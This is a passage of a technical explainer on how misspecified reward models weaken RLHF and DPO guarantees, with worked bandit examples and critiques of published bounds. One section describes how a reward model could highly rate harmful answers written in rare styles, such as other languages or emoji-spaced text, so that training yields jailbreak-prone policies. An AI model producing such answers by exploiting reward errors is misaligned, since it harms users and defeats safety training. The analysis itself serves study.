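The best distribution may require data on up to d(d + 1)/2 responses. Lattimore and colleagues show that about 4d log log d + 16 responses are enough if the learner accepts lengths of up to √(2d). With 4,096 features, as in LLaMA 7B, that is about 35,000 responses.

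To see the effect of the factor √d, suppose ε is 0.03 and d is 4,096. The best linear reward then predicts every choice probability to within 1.5 percentage points. But 2ε(1 + √d) is 3.9, and people prefer a response whose reward is higher by 3.9 about 98% of the time. So even with the best possible data and a linear reward that could predict people's choices almost perfectly, the proof guarantees very little about the policy. The policy may do much better, but this proof cannot show it.

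Developers are unlikely to have data this good. To find the best distribution, the algorithm must examine the features of every available response, a requirement that Lattimore and colleagues list as an open problem. This isn't feasible for text, so developers instead compare responses that a model happens to generate, and the lengths can be far larger than √d. For example, with only A–B comparisons, the length was 9 although √d was 1.

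### Could a better method avoid the factor?

The error bound for least squares doesn't rule out a better learner whose loss is close to ε. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which no learner can achieve this efficiently. An agent makes a series of left-or-right choices that lead through a tree to one of many final states. Exactly one final state has a reward of 1, and the others have a reward of 0. Without features, the agent can only try the final states one by one.

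Suppose each final state has a random feature vector of length 1. In a space with enough dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular. If d is at least 8 log(k)/ε², there are k such vectors whose pairwise inner products are all at most ε in absolute value. Let θ be the feature vector of the rewarding state. The linear reward θ·φ is then exactly 1 for that state and within ε of 0 for every other, so its worst-case error is at most ε. But the same features would fit equally well if any other final state had the reward, so they give the agent no information about which state has it.

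For a tree with T levels, Du and colleagues prove that finding a policy within 1/2 of the best, with 90% probability, takes at least the order of

min{number of states, 2^T, exp(dε²/16)}

attempts. This holds even if the agent knows in advance where every choice leads. Du and colleagues argue that the result may matter in practice, since almost all random features make the example hard and modern networks have a large d. The size of the exponential weakens this argument. With 4,096 features and an error of 0.1, it is only about 13. It does not reach a million until the error is about 0.23, on a scale where total reward is between 0 and 1.

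Two replies followed within weeks. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, consider a single choice among k actions with rewards between 0 and 1. They prove that a learner can find an action within ε′ of the best in about 3d log(1 + 1/(dε²)) trials, however many actions there are, provided that

ε′ ≥ 2ε(1 + √(3d log(1 + 1/(dε²)))).

The two theorems apply to different ranges of ε√d, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier one. The hard example requires ε√d to be at least √(8 log k), while the efficient method requires it to be small. With 4,096 features and a million actions, the hard example needs an ε of about 0.16 or more. The efficient method can get within 1/4 of the best action if ε is at most about 0.0004. Between these values, neither theorem shows whether a learner can get that close efficiently.

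Van Roy and Dong explain the difference by how informative the features are. If a few features approximate the reward very closely, whoever chose them must have known something about the reward. If there are many features and the error is moderate, random features can achieve the same error. So we have to judge the error ε relative to the number of features d to tell whether the features are useful. The features of a pretrained language model are not random, which is a reason to expect better than the worst case, but a bound that depends only on ε and d does not reflect this.

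The paper by Lattimore and colleagues was the other reply. For any target loss δ above ε, they prove that some set of features forces a learner to look up the exact rewards of at least

½ exp[(d − 1)/8 × (ε/δ)²]

responses on average. The number of responses must be exponentially large too, since otherwise the learner could simply check them all. A learner that insists on a loss close to ε therefore needs a number of queries that is exponential in d. If it accepts a loss of order ε√d, a number of queries that grows only slightly faster than d is enough. In a later version of their paper, Du and colleagues accept that both replies show their bound to have the right dependence on ε and d. The remaining disagreement is over what to call a good representation.

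These bounds on the loss grow at the same rate with d, apart from logarithmic factors, but their values are far apart at realistic sizes. The table gives the loss that Lattimore and colleagues' two bounds imply for a learner that can look up the exact rewards of a million responses it chooses.

| Number of features | Smallest loss that any method can guarantee for the hardest features | Loss that least squares guarantees for any features |
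|---|---|---|
| 768 | at least 2.6ε | 80ε |
| 4,096 | at least 5.9ε | 183ε |
| 12,288 | at least 10.3ε | 316ε |

The two columns differ by a factor of about 30. For a model with 4,096 features, the theory shows that some amplification is unavoidable in the worst case, but it doesn't establish whether that amplification is closer to 6 or to 180.

Some sets of features may be much easier than the worst case. Lattimore and colleagues measure how hard a given set is by comparing the largest value a linear reward can take on any response with its largest value on the responses the learner checked. In the three-answer example, if the learner checks A and B, a linear reward that is at most 1 on both can be as large as 10 at C, so the ratio is 10. If it checks C, the ratio is 1. They prove that the smallest ratio the learner can achieve with a given number of queries determines the estimation error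 to within about a factor of two.

Learners that collect feedback while they operate also have this problem. Lattimore and colleagues analyse a learner that acts n times and steadily eliminates actions that look bad. Its average loss per action is at most of order √(d log(nk)/n) + ε√d log(n). Only the first term disappears as n grows, and a matching example shows that a term of roughly the second one's size is unavoidable as long as there are more actions than the learner can try.

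An algorithm's total loss can grow in proportion to time even if the linear model is wrong about only one action. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) shows this for any algorithm that achieves the best possible learning rate when rewards are exactly linear. To learn that fast, the algorithm must try at least one of the inferior actions only a few times. If that action's reward is in fact much higher than the linear model predicts, the algorithm is unlikely to discover this, and it keeps choosing worse actions.

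Extra structure can remove the factor √d, though sometimes the bound on the number of queries is then very large. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) shows that a learner can reach a loss of order ε when only s of the d weights are non-zero. With 4,096 features, three of them relevant, and an ε of 0.03, the bound is of order 10¹⁴ queries.

### Longer tasks

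When a task has many steps, the system has to estimate how its current action affects later rewards, and errors can accumulate. Lattimore and colleagues analyse a learner with access to a simulator. Here ε is the error in a linear approximation to the expected total reward that follows each state and action, for every policy. The learner estimates these totals for its current policy at a few well-chosen points, extends the estimates to all other states by a linear fit, switches to the actions that look best, and repeats. The final loss is of order

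ε√d/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from errors that carry over from each round to the next. The other arises because a policy that chooses slightly wrong actions loses reward at every step. With γ = 0.99, the two factors together multiply the loss by 10,000.

*Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in $q^\pi$-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) reduces the loss to order ε√d/(1 − γ), apart from logarithms, so the multiplier falls from 10,000 to 100. Its method changes the policy's action in a state only if the estimated improvement is larger than the possible estimation error. Lattimore and colleagues had believed that the earlier bound could not be improved. The paper also proves that any method with a substantially smaller guarantee needs exponentially many queries in the worst case.

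The standard theory of RLHF treats a whole response as one action, so the horizon doesn't add to the possible loss. The horizon would matter for a system whose reward depends on a long conversation or a task with many steps.

### Low average error, high regret

The factor √d applies to the largest error over all responses but not to the average error over the data. Lattimore and colleagues point out that if a learner sees n responses from a distribution and predicts the rewards of new responses from the same distribution, its average squared error is of order d/n + ε². A linear reward model can therefore be very accurate on average on held-out data and still be badly wrong about the response the policy chooses.

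This can happen with any reward model, even one flexible enough to represent the true reward. In a summary of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study when a low average error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy's regret, which is how far its value falls below the best policy's, divided by the difference in value between the best and worst policies. Regret therefore ranges from 0 to 1, and the reward error is also measured relative to the range of possible values. They call a data distribution safe, for a given average error η and regret L, if every reward model with an average error of at most η leads to a policy with regret below L.

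They first show that a data distribution is safe for a small enough η if it gives every response positive probability. With a KL penalty, a small enough η also ensures that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy is already optimal for the penalised objective. But the required η may be tiny, because it is proportional to the probability of the rarest response.

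With a single prompt and no penalty, the decomposition of the loss shows why. If the policy has regret L, the errors on the best response and the chosen response add up to at least L, so they contribute at least L times the probability of the rarest response to the average error. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, this argument guarantees regret below 0.1 only if the average error is below one ten-millionth. Fluri and colleagues prove that their general condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

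For a fixed η, many data distributions are unsafe. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L, and the responses it uses have a total probability of at most η in the data. A reward model can rate those responses highest and be correct on all others. Its average error is then at most η, but the policy that maximises it has regret of at least L. If there are at least 1/η policies with regret of at least L (100 when η = 0.01) and no two of them share a response, every distribution is unsafe, because at least one policy's responses must have a total probability of at most η.

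Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. It could give a harmful answer in many styles, such as other languages or text with an emoji in place of every space, and some of these will have almost no examples in the training data. A reward model that mistakenly gives high reward to harmful answers in one of these rare styles would still have a low average error, but training might lead the policy to produce them.

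A KL penalty doesn't rule this out. The relevant theorem assumes that annotators compare responses sampled from the reference policy. It has two conditions:

- The reference policy gives every response a positive probability.
- For every prompt, some response has a true reward below (1 − L) times the highest reward plus L times the lowest, and the reference policy gives this response a sufficiently low probability.

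There is then a reward model that predicts people's choices to within η on average, but the policy trained on it with the penalty has regret of at least L.

The penalty fails here because it grows slowly as a response becomes rarer. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/τ). Suppose a harmful response has a reference probability of one in a million, τ is 0.1, and the reward model gives every other response 0. A reward of 1.4 would make the policy produce the harmful response more than half the time. Fewer than two comparisons in a million would include that response, so the average error in the predicted choice probabilities would be less than 0.000002.

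These are worst-case results. They show that a bad reward model with a low average error exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this and note that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests. They propose their results as a possible explanation for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce responses it was trained to refuse. They also call the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They derive an exact test of whether a distribution is safe when there is no penalty, but the test requires knowing the true reward.

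In all these theorems the reward model can be any function, including the true reward, so all the failures can occur without misspecification. A linear model is more constrained, because it can't raise the reward of one rare response without also changing the rewards of others with similar features. But it can still fail, even when the true reward is linear. Suppose the true reward in the three-answer example were −0.5φ, and annotators compared only A and B. With 1,000 comparisons, the learned slope would be positive in about 21% of datasets, and the policy would then pick C, the worst answer. This would fall to about 0.6% of datasets with 10,000 comparisons, and almost none with a million. With the original, slightly non-linear rewards, more comparisons instead make the policy more likely to pick C.

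## Does training the policy directly on preferences avoid the problem?

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers often use to avoid training a separate reward model, still fits a reward and can misspecify it. It computes that reward from the policy's probabilities, so the rewards it can fit depend on the policies that the language model can represent. If those policies use the same features as a linear reward model, DPO learns the same policy as RLHF and has the same loss. A richer policy class can do better, as long as the comparisons cover the responses the policy will choose among.

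### The reward inside a policy

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. Their derivation starts from the penalised objective in the last stage of RLHF. For any reward r, define the policy

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. If we solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective, we get, for any policy π,

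E_π[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative. The best policy is therefore π_r, and its reward is

r(x, y) = τ log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + τ log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for text, because it is a sum over every possible response. But both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels from the difference in their rewards, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference. DPO puts this expression into the likelihood and maximises

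(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(τ log[π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)] − τ log[π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)])

over policies. This is the likelihood that developers use to fit a reward model, with τ log(π/π_ref) in place of r. That quantity is the policy's implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

If the policy class contained every possible policy, the implicit reward could match any true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, but real language models have far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses. Theorists often study log-linear policies, which give each response a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) for some feature map ψ. If the reference policy is also log-linear, with weights θ_ref, then the implicit reward is linear in ψ and equals τ(θ − θ_ref)·ψ(x, y) plus a constant for each prompt. If ψ is the same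 as the reward model's φ, DPO maximises the same likelihood as reward-model training, over the same class and data, and converges to the same best-fit parameter.

In the three-answer example, suppose the reference policy picks answers uniformly and the trained policy assigns each a probability proportional to exp(wφ). If annotators compare only A and B, DPO learns τw = +0.1. The policy then picks C, the worst answer, 56% of the time when τ is 0.1 and more than 99.9% when τ is 0.01.

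A policy with a free probability for each answer would not extend the line to C, but the A–B comparisons would not determine C's probability. If annotators compared all three pairs, this policy would recover the true rewards exactly. With τ at 0.01, it would pick B 73% of the time and A the rest, leaving a gap of about 0.003. This is smaller than the gap for any policy trained on a linear reward in φ, because a linear reward never ranks B first.

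### A bound that is too small

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison of the two methods when the true reward is not linear. Here, "two-stage training" means the older method, fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it.

 Their setting has finitely many prompts and responses, Bradley-Terry choices, rewards between 0 and 1, and log-linear policies.

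When the true reward is linear, the bound on the suboptimality gap is of order Λ_R√(d_R/n) for two-stage training and Λ_P·d_P/(τn) for DPO, where n is the number of comparisons and τ is the weight on the KL penalty. d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. Λ_R and Λ_P measure coverage, and they are large when the compared responses barely differ in some feature direction. Both bounds also include a term D for the reward lost to the KL penalty. If τ is of order √(d_P/n), the two bounds shrink at the same rate as n grows, and the method with fewer features to learn has the advantage.

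When the best linear reward is off by up to ε, the bounds become

- two-stage training: D + (order Λ_R√(d_R/n)) + 2ε
- DPO: D + (order Λ_P·d_P/(τn)) + the smaller of 2ε and a term of order τ · KL(π_θ* ‖ π_r*).

Here π_r* is the best policy under the true reward with the penalty, and π_θ* is its best log-linear approximation. Nika and colleagues conclude that two-stage training has an error that more data cannot remove, while lowering τ as the data grows can shrink DPO's error.

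The 2ε in the first bound conflicts with the three-answer example, where the policy loses 0.48 and 2ε is 0.06. The original example does not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because some of its rewards are negative. Adding 0.5 to every true reward, which affects no comparison, and using 1 − φ as the feature fixes this.

| Answer | Feature 1 − φ | True reward | Linear reward 0.5(1 − φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
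| A | 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case error ε is still 0.03. Suppose the policy has a separate feature for each answer, so its class contains the best penalised policy, as the theorem assumes. Linear rewards now stay between 0 and 1 only if the weight does too. The weight that best fits comparisons of A and B is −0.1, so the best allowed weight is 0. The learned reward is then 0 for every answer, so the trained policy is the reference policy.

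If the reference policy is uniform, its average true reward is 0.317 and the gap is 0.163. With unlimited data and τ at 0.01, the theorem limits the gap to at most 0.06 plus a penalty term of 0.008. If the reference policy instead gave C 90% of the time and split the rest evenly, the gap would be 0.43 and the bound would still be below 0.1. Both gaps exceed the bound, so the bound is false as stated. This check is not in the paper, but it is easy to reproduce.

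The error comes from one step in the appendix. The proof splits the difference between the true and learned rewards into two parts: the difference between the true reward and its best linear approximation, which contributes at most 2ε, and the difference between that approximation and the learned reward. To bound the second part, Nika and colleagues cite their theorem for linear rewards, in which the learned weights converge to the true ones. When the reward is not linear, the weights converge to the best-fit parameter, which may be far from the best worst-case approximation. In the original example the two slopes are +0.1 and −0.5, and more data does not reduce the difference.

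The amplification bound for fitted linear rewards suggests replacing 2ε with roughly 2ε(1 + 2Λ_R). With only A–B comparisons, Λ_R is 10. The paper is still right that two-stage training leaves an error that more data cannot remove, but that error can be many times larger than 2ε.

### How DPO escapes in the theorem

The second bound depends on an assumption about the policy class. In the main text, Nika and colleagues assume that some log-linear policy equals π_r*. The formula for the implicit reward then gives

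r*(x, y) = τ(θ* − θ_ref)·ψ(x, y) + a constant for the prompt,

provided the reference policy is log-linear, as their theorem also requires. So the true reward is linear after all, in the policy's features ψ. The KL divergence in the bound is zero, and DPO has no misspecification to overcome. The theorem gives DPO features that can express the reward and gives two-stage training features that cannot. A linear reward model that used ψ would escape in the same way.

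The appendix drops this assumption and lets π_θ* be an approximation. The proof then has the same weakness as the first one, because it takes its statistical error term from a theorem about linear rewards. The claim that lowering τ removes the remaining error also becomes doubtful. By the identity used to derive DPO, τ · KL(π ‖ π_r*) is exactly how far a policy π falls short of the best penalised true reward. For a fixed policy, this shortfall approaches the ordinary suboptimality gap as τ goes to zero. The shortfall therefore vanishes only if the policy itself approaches the best one as τ goes to zero.

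For the log-linear policy that DPO learns from A–B comparisons, however, the KL divergence from π_r* rises from 2.4 to 48 when τ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so the product of τ and the divergence rises from 0.24 to 0.48. Nika and colleagues do state that their conclusion requires the divergence to stay bounded. The term also hides a factor of Y·e^(2B), where Y is the number of possible responses and B is a cap on the size of the policy's weights. For text, Y alone is large enough to make the bound numerically useless.

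### Which class is too small?

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* considers separately the two kinds of misspecification that Nika and colleagues' assumptions link. It assumes that both methods have unlimited comparisons of responses sampled from the reference policy and optimise perfectly. It scores policies by the penalised true reward, which both methods aim to maximise.

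| | Policy class contains the best policy | Policy class is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains the true reward | Both find the best policy | Two-stage training does at least as well |
| Reward class is too small | DPO does at least as well | Either can win, and they tie if the classes match |

In an example that covers several of these cases, answers P and Q each have a true reward of 1, and answer M has a true reward of 0. M's feature value is halfway between those of P and Q, so every linear reward function scores M halfway between P and Q.

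Suppose first that the reward model is linear and the policy class contains every policy. Annotators prefer P to M as often as they prefer Q to M. A slope that raises P above M also lowers Q below M, so the best-fit slope is zero. The learned reward is then the same for all three answers, so two-stage training returns the reference policy. DPO makes P and Q more likely and M less likely because its policy is unrestricted. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the penalised true reward is 0.67 for two-stage training and 0.96 for DPO.

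When the reward model can represent any reward function but the policy must be log-linear, two-stage training learns the true reward and then looks for the best policy in that class. It can make M rarer by shifting towards either P or Q, since the two are equally good. DPO requires the policy's probabilities to predict every comparison, including that P and Q are equally good and that both beat M. The best compromise is again a slope of zero, so DPO stays at the reference policy. In a version where P and Q have a reward of 12, τ is 1 and the policy's weight is capped, two-stage training achieves a penalised reward of at least 9.9, compared with about 8 for DPO.

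 DPO's value is exactly 8, the average reward of the reference policy.

When the linear reward model and the log-linear policy share their features, both classes are too small to represent non-linear preferences. RLHF and DPO then produce identical policies, because RLHF's reward model and DPO's implicit reward are fitted by maximising the same likelihood over the same class. DPO therefore has no advantage in this case, which is the closest to the standard theory.

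If the reward class is strictly larger than the policy class, or the reverse, either two-stage training or DPO can do better, depending on the case. In one of the paper's constructions, the reward class contains a single reward, which ranks P above M and M above Q. This reward is wrong, but it breaks the tie between P and Q, and two-stage training scores 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO. When the policy class is limited, a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy.

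### Why fresh comparisons can help

Online DPO collects new comparisons during training, using responses from the current policy. It can beat the other two methods even when the classes match and are both too small. In the paper's example, P has a true reward of 24, Q has 12 and M has 0. The features are as before, and τ is 1. The policy gives P, Q and M probabilities proportional to e^(s/2), e^(−s/2) and 1, with s between −4 and 4.

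P is by far the best answer, so s should be large. But a larger s also makes M more likely relative to Q, and annotators almost always prefer Q to M. When comparisons are drawn from the uniform reference policy, a third of the pairs are Q–M, and these limit s to about 1.5. The resulting policy gives P 59% of the time, for a penalised reward of 15.6.

When the comparisons come from the current policy, Q appears less often as s rises. Q–M pairs make up 13% of the comparisons between different answers at s = 1.5 and less than 2% at s = 4. They therefore have less influence on training, and online DPO raises s to its cap. The policy then gives P 87% of the time, and the penalised reward is 20.3. The linear reward is still wrong about Q and M, but this has little effect because the policy rarely gives Q.

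A calculation in the paper's appendix explains the pattern. Suppose the policy class can express π_r for every reward r in the reward class. The change to the reward model that most improves the policy's true penalised reward is then the one that most reduces

E[((r*(y) − r*(y′)) − (r(y) − r(y′)))²],

where y and y′ both come from the current policy. The reward model should therefore be accurate about the responses that the trained policy gives, whereas maximum likelihood makes it accurate about the responses in the data. Online collection brings the two closer. It would also help in the A–B example, since a policy that drifted towards C would soon produce comparisons that include C, and a small share of these is enough to turn the slope negative.

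Fresh comparisons may not help when the reward class is adequate and only the policy class is too small. The paper proves that online DPO can then remain at the same poor policy as ordinary DPO, even when it samples pairs with PILAF, a method designed to make DPO's updates resemble those of two-stage training. That resemblance depends on the implicit reward already being close to the true one, so it is weakest when misspecification is severe.

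### Evidence from language models

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* tests these predictions on GPT-2 large, a 774-million-parameter model, using prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. An existing harmlessness model served as the true reward. The researchers weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, and weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. They ran each experiment three times.

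Two-stage training did better than DPO when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weak, which the researchers attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. These results match the theory, but the DPO runs used the online version, so fresh comparisons may partly explain DPO's advantage when the reward model was weak.

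Developers therefore need to know which class is more likely to be too small in practice. The reward model is often smaller than the policy, which suggests that its class is. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion. But the policy has a harder function to represent. A reward model scores a finished response, while the policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the first token well, the policy has to account for how the reference policy would probably continue after that token.

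For example, suppose a response has two tokens, and the reward is 1 if the second is correct and 0 otherwise. The reference policy gets the second token right half the time when the first token is A, and 5% of the time when it is B. With τ at 0.1, the optimal policy must raise the odds of A over B by a factor of 10, even though the reward doesn't depend on the first token. So a reward that is linear in a model's features can have an optimal policy that isn't log-linear in them.

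The same difficulty affects how much data DPO needs, even without misspecification. The paper constructs a two-token task in which only k of the d weights for the first token's reward are non-zero. Because of this sparsity, a reward model trained on n comparisons can reach an average squared error of order k log(d)/n. The best policy's weights are not sparse, so DPO's error is of order d/n. In one study cited in the paper, effective reward models used between 4.2% and 7.5% of their features. With 4,096 features, and ignoring constants, DPO's error would be about 1.6 to 2.9 times as large as the reward model's. The reward model's advantage also requires a computationally hard search over sets of features, and the efficient alternative has a weaker guarantee. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models did learn more than DPO from the same data.

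### When DPO makes the policy worse

In the P, Q and M examples, DPO at worst leaves the policy unchanged. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can also make the policy worse. They first prove that DPO selects whichever of the policy's implicit rewards fits best in KL divergence, just as maximum likelihood does for a misspecified reward model.

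Their example has three answers, S, T and U, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter w and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^w, e^(−w) and 1. The reference policy is uniform, with w = 0. The implicit rewards are therefore α, −α and 0 up to a constant, where α = τw. Any such reward differs from the true one by at least 0.75 on some answer.

Suppose nearly all comparisons are between S and U. Annotators prefer S, whose reward is higher by 1, so DPO learns an α close to 1. This makes S more likely, which automatically makes T, the best answer, less likely. The table shows the results when τ is 1.

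| Policy | Probability of T | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons S–U | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 48% | 2.17 |
| Best penalised policy in the class | 66% | 2.42 |

DPO reverses the order of S and T and lowers the average reward below its starting value, even though all the preferences in this example follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are unlimited comparisons. With balanced data, it improves the policy. Gopalan and colleagues assume a highly unbalanced dataset, but the reversal doesn't need one. If S–T and T–U comparisons are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once S–U comparisons exceed about 65% of the total. In the A–B example, the failure disappeared once a tiny fraction of comparisons included C. Moderate imbalance is enough here because the reward is much further from linear.

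Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with two-stage training, where they say the average reward can never fall below the reference policy's. That holds when the learned reward is correct, because the reference policy is always an option and has no penalty. If the reward model is misspecified, the true average reward can fall below the reference policy's, as the policy that picks C shows.

### Giving DPO somewhere to put the error

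The method that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, builds on how policies behave near the reference policy. If τ is large, the trained parameters θ stay close to the reference parameters θ_ref, and the implicit reward is approximately

τ g(x, y)·(θ − θ_ref), where g(x, y) is the gradient of log π_θ(y|x) at θ_ref.

So even for a neural network, DPO with a large τ fits an approximately linear reward. Its features are the gradients g, one for each model parameter.

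Two-stage training with the true reward behaves differently in the same region. Its change in parameters is approximately

θ − θ_ref ≈ (1/τ) · E_ref[g gᵀ]⁻¹ · E_ref[g r*],

where the averages are over responses from the reference policy. The reward affects this step only through E_ref[g r*]. If we add to the reward any function δ for which E_ref[g δ] = 0, the policy ends up in the same place. Many different rewards are therefore equivalent as far as the policy is concerned.

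AuxDPO adds auxiliary variables of this kind to DPO's implicit reward and fits them at the same time as the policy. The variables can account for the part of people's preferences that the policy cannot express, so this part no longer distorts the policy's parameters. Only the policy is needed after training.

In the example with S, T and U, the condition on δ is that it must be equal for S and T. Up to a constant, the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, which we can write as

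(1, 2, 0) = −0.5 × (1, −1, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The first part is an implicit reward that the policy can express, and the second is δ. The fit is now exact, so with enough comparisons of all three pairs, it no longer depends on how common each pair is. The learned α is −0.5, which favours T. With τ = 1, T's probability would be 51% and the average true reward would be 2.20. This is below the best policy's 2.42 because the method relies on an approximation for large τ.

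Auxiliary variables can't make up for missing comparisons. If annotators compare only S and U, the data determine the sum of α and the auxiliary term but not how to divide it between them. A language model has far more possible prompts and responses than there are comparisons, so unrestricted auxiliary variables could explain the preferences without changing the policy at all. Gopalan and colleagues therefore restrict them. They report that AuxDPO outperformed DPO in small bandit problems and, when used to tune language models, consistently matched held-out human preferences better. Those results support the method for ordinary prompts and responses, but they do not bound the suboptimality gap.

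## How can the degree of misspecification be measured?

Developers would like to measure both how far people's rewards are from linear and how much reward the trained policy loses as a result. Researchers have proposed many measures, but none captures both unless the true reward is known. The measures developers could compute from their own comparisons can be zero even when the policy's loss is as large as possible.

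### Underestimation

Let B_lin be the bound on the suboptimality gap that a theorem gives when we assume a linear reward. Underestimation is the amount by which the true gap exceeds this bound:

U = SubOpt(π̂) − B_lin.

If U is positive, the policy's loss exceeds the theorem's bound. If U is zero or negative, the bound holds even though the theorem's assumption is false, perhaps because the bound was already loose.

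In the three-answer example, suppose a developer has a million comparisons of A and B and believes that the reward is linear. The learned slope has a 95% margin of error of about 0.04. No two answers differ by more than 1 in feature value, so B_lin, the most the policy would lose under a linear reward, is also about 0.04. The policy actually picks C and loses 0.48, so U is 0.44. With only 10,000 comparisons, the margin is 0.39, and U is 0.09 if the policy picks C and −0.38 if noise leads it to pick A. More comparisons shrink B_lin towards zero but not the gap, so the underestimation grows.

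In a problem with d = 100 features and n = 1,000,000 comparisons, the statistical term √(d/n) is 0.01, ignoring constants and assuming good coverage. If the worst-case error ε is 0.03 and misspecification adds 2ε to the bound, the added term is 0.06, six times the statistical one. The misspecification term is the larger of the two once n exceeds about 28,000. For a reward fitted to the best possible data, the proven misspecification term is instead 2ε(1 + √d), or 0.66.

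These figures give only an upper limit on the underestimation, U. If B_mis is a valid bound that allows for misspecification, the gap is at most B_mis, so U is at most B_mis − B_lin. That limit is 0.06 or 0.66 here, depending on which bound applies, and U could still be negative.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of B_lin in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They assume that the reward is linear and that the learner can observe the true rewards of responses to n training prompts. They split the gap into a concentration error, an optimisation error and a generalisation error, and prove that the gap of the policy that does best on the training prompts shrinks at the rate 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. If the reward were not linear, the best policy would lie outside the class they study. The gap would then have a fourth part, the reward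 that no policy in the class can reach, and more prompts would not reduce it.

No published study appears to have measured U directly. Doing so would require the true reward of both the trained policy and the best policy, as well as a bound with explicit constants. Many theorems give only the rate at which the bound shrinks. Existing work instead measures quantities that contribute to U, mainly the error in the reward.

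### How far is the best linear reward from the true one?

The standard measure is the worst-case approximation error. Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, we can allow a constant c(x) for each prompt:

ε = min over θ and c of max over x, y of |r*(x, y) − θ·φ(x, y) − c(x)|.

In the three-answer example, the constant lowers ε from 0.03 to 0.0285. The best line has a slope of −0.47 and is off by 0.0285 at all three answers.

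Together with coverage, ε bounds the loss, but the loss is hard to predict from ε alone. We have seen a small ε with a loss of 0.48. A large ε can also come with a small loss. If C's true reward changes from −0.50 to −5, the best line is off by 0.25, about nine times as much as before. But if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the policy still picks A and still loses only 0.01. The linear reward is much less accurate about how bad C is, but this doesn't matter because the policy avoids C.

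Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, use a milder measure. They consider a learner that receives a context xₜ in each of T rounds, chooses from a set of actions Aₜ and observes a numerical loss. In the terms used here, contexts are prompts and actions are responses. Their measure takes the worst error among the available actions in each round and averages its square over the rounds:

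ε_T = min over θ of √[(1/T) Σₜ max over a in Aₜ of (r*(xₜ, a) − θ·φ(xₜ, a))²].

ε_T is never larger than ε without the constants c(x), and it can be much smaller. If some linear reward is exact for 99% of prompts and off by up to 0.3 for the rest, ε_T is at most 0.03. The reduction comes entirely from averaging over prompts. Within each prompt, ε_T still uses the response with the largest error, even if the learner would never choose it. A severe error on a rare kind of prompt also has little effect on the average.

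Foster and colleagues prove that a learner's total loss is at most of order d√T log T + ε_T√d·T, so the loss per round approaches a level of order ε_T√d. Their algorithm achieves this bound without knowing ε_T. It runs several copies of a simpler algorithm (about 13 for a million rounds), each tuned to a different level of misspecification, and a master algorithm uses the observed losses to learn which copy to follow. This limits the damage from misspecification but does not estimate it. Foster and colleagues remark that it appears impossible to estimate either ε or ε_T without the true average losses.

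### Should errors on bad responses count less?

Because errors on bad responses may do no harm, Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, proposed to judge the error on each action relative to how bad the action is. Let r_max be the highest true reward. A linear function f, which may include a constant, has a gap-adjusted error of

ρ = max over y of |f(y) − r*(y)| / (r_max − r*(y)).

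At the best action the denominator is zero, so f must be exactly right there. With ρ at 0.1, f may be off by 0.1 for an action whose true reward is 1 below the best, but by only 0.001 for an action 0.01 below it. The definition also requires ρ to be below 1, so f and the true reward have the same best action.

The advantage is that misspecification no longer adds a fixed amount to the loss. Suppose that an action falls short of the best by Δ under the true reward and by Δ_f under f. Since f is exact at the best action and wrong by at most ρΔ at the other, Δ ≤ Δ_f + ρΔ, and so

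Δ ≤ Δ_f/(1 − ρ).

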